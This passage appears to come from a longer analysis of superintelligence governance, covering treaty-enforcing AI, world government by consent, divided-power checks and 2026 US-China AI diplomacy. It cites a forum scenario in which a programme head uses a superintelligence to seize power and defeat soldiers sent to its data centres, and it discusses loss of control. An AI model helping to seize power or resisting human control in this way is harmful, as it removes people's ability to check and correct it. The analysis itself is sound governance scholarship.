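They think the perceived harm from losing control is rising, and cite warnings by researchers, new government safety institutes, and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence before it is shown to be safe and controllable. The institutes are better evidence than the poll because a moratorium depends on what leaders in Washington and Beijing would give up to avoid that harm.

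### World government by consent

Governments that trusted a machine to enforce one treaty might let it enforce others, until it could settle any dispute between them. They would then have created a singleton by agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the major powers might accept stronger global government to manage explosive technological growth and stop themselves from racing.

Few large governments have formed purely by consent. Hobbes distinguished between people who agree to obey a ruler and people who submit to a conqueror. Morris, who credits war with building larger societies, finds that the two always go together in practice. The American states, for example, adopted their constitution by agreement, but only a civil war settled whether they could leave.

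Morris gives no date for the peaceful unification he hopes for, though in 2012 he called the next fifty years the most important in history. In 1978 the anthropologist Robert Carneiro extrapolated the long decline in the number of independent political units and projected a single world state around 2300. The political scientist Alexander Wendt, in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), guessed that it would take one or two centuries. Neither considered superintelligence in his forecast, and the number of states has recently grown. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today.

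The great powers would also compete over the constitution. Votes by population would favour India and China, votes by wealth would favour the United States, and each power would want a veto. Balance-of-power theory would be a good guide to these negotiations, but it would no longer apply if they succeeded, because there would be no great powers left.

Such a government might be as hard to remove as any other singleton. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that it could staff itself with copies of a perfectly loyal AI system and replace them with fresh copies at any time. In the forum post *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, the head of an American superintelligence programme decides to seize power, and the superintelligence defeats any soldiers the president sends to capture the data centres. The director of a world treaty agency could seize power in the same way, with no foreign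 army to oppose him.

Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh address this danger in a 2024 essay on superintelligence and republican constitutionalism, the tradition of preventing tyranny by dividing power. Rendall and colleagues quote their warning that a superintelligence "would have the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God".

Deudney set out the underlying theory in an earlier book, *Bounding Power*, which Inoguchi (2008) praised for helping to revive classical political theory. Deudney holds that people are unsafe when nobody restrains their neighbours and also when nobody restrains their ruler. They therefore need a union whose members can check both one another and the central government. His main example is the United States before the Civil War, when the states had their own militias and the federal army was small.

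A treaty machine built on this principle might have separate systems to detect violations, judge them and punish them, with different countries controlling them. But each check on the machine's power would also make it easier to defy. If any one of five members could switch it off, a member that planned to cheat could switch it off first. If switching it off required three of the five, an alliance of three could keep it running and use it to rule the other two. Members would have to watch for such alliances, much as great powers do now.

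### What companies and governments have done so far

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group's researchers think people can slow superintelligence down enough for the world to prepare, but cannot prevent it.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a leading AI company, made a similar appeal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. This is roughly what the theory would predict, because a company can admit evaluators without losing much if its rivals refuse to, but it could lose its lead by slowing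 down alone.

The American government has been unwilling to slow down. Rendall and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report from September in which Donald Trump said that a smart president was all the country needed to rein in AI. Later that month, according to CBS News, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

Yet Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that it has not consistently been racing. In the model of a moratorium, a frontrunner whose rival is pausing will race only if it thinks losing control would do very little harm. If the American government races without believing this, it must believe that China is racing too, and it may be wrong.

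Even so, the two governments have started to talk. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for discussing AI incidents, Axios and Reuters reported. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". On 4 October, according to Gizmodo, Trump named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". The next exchange with China is due by November.

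The incident channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. It could be very useful if an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese ministry's computers and Beijing had to decide within hours whether it was under attack. But hotlines and dialogues don't limit what the two countries build.

Rendall and colleagues recommend cooperation that needs no enforcer. No government gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about keeping control. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, locks that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and both countries went on building the weapons.
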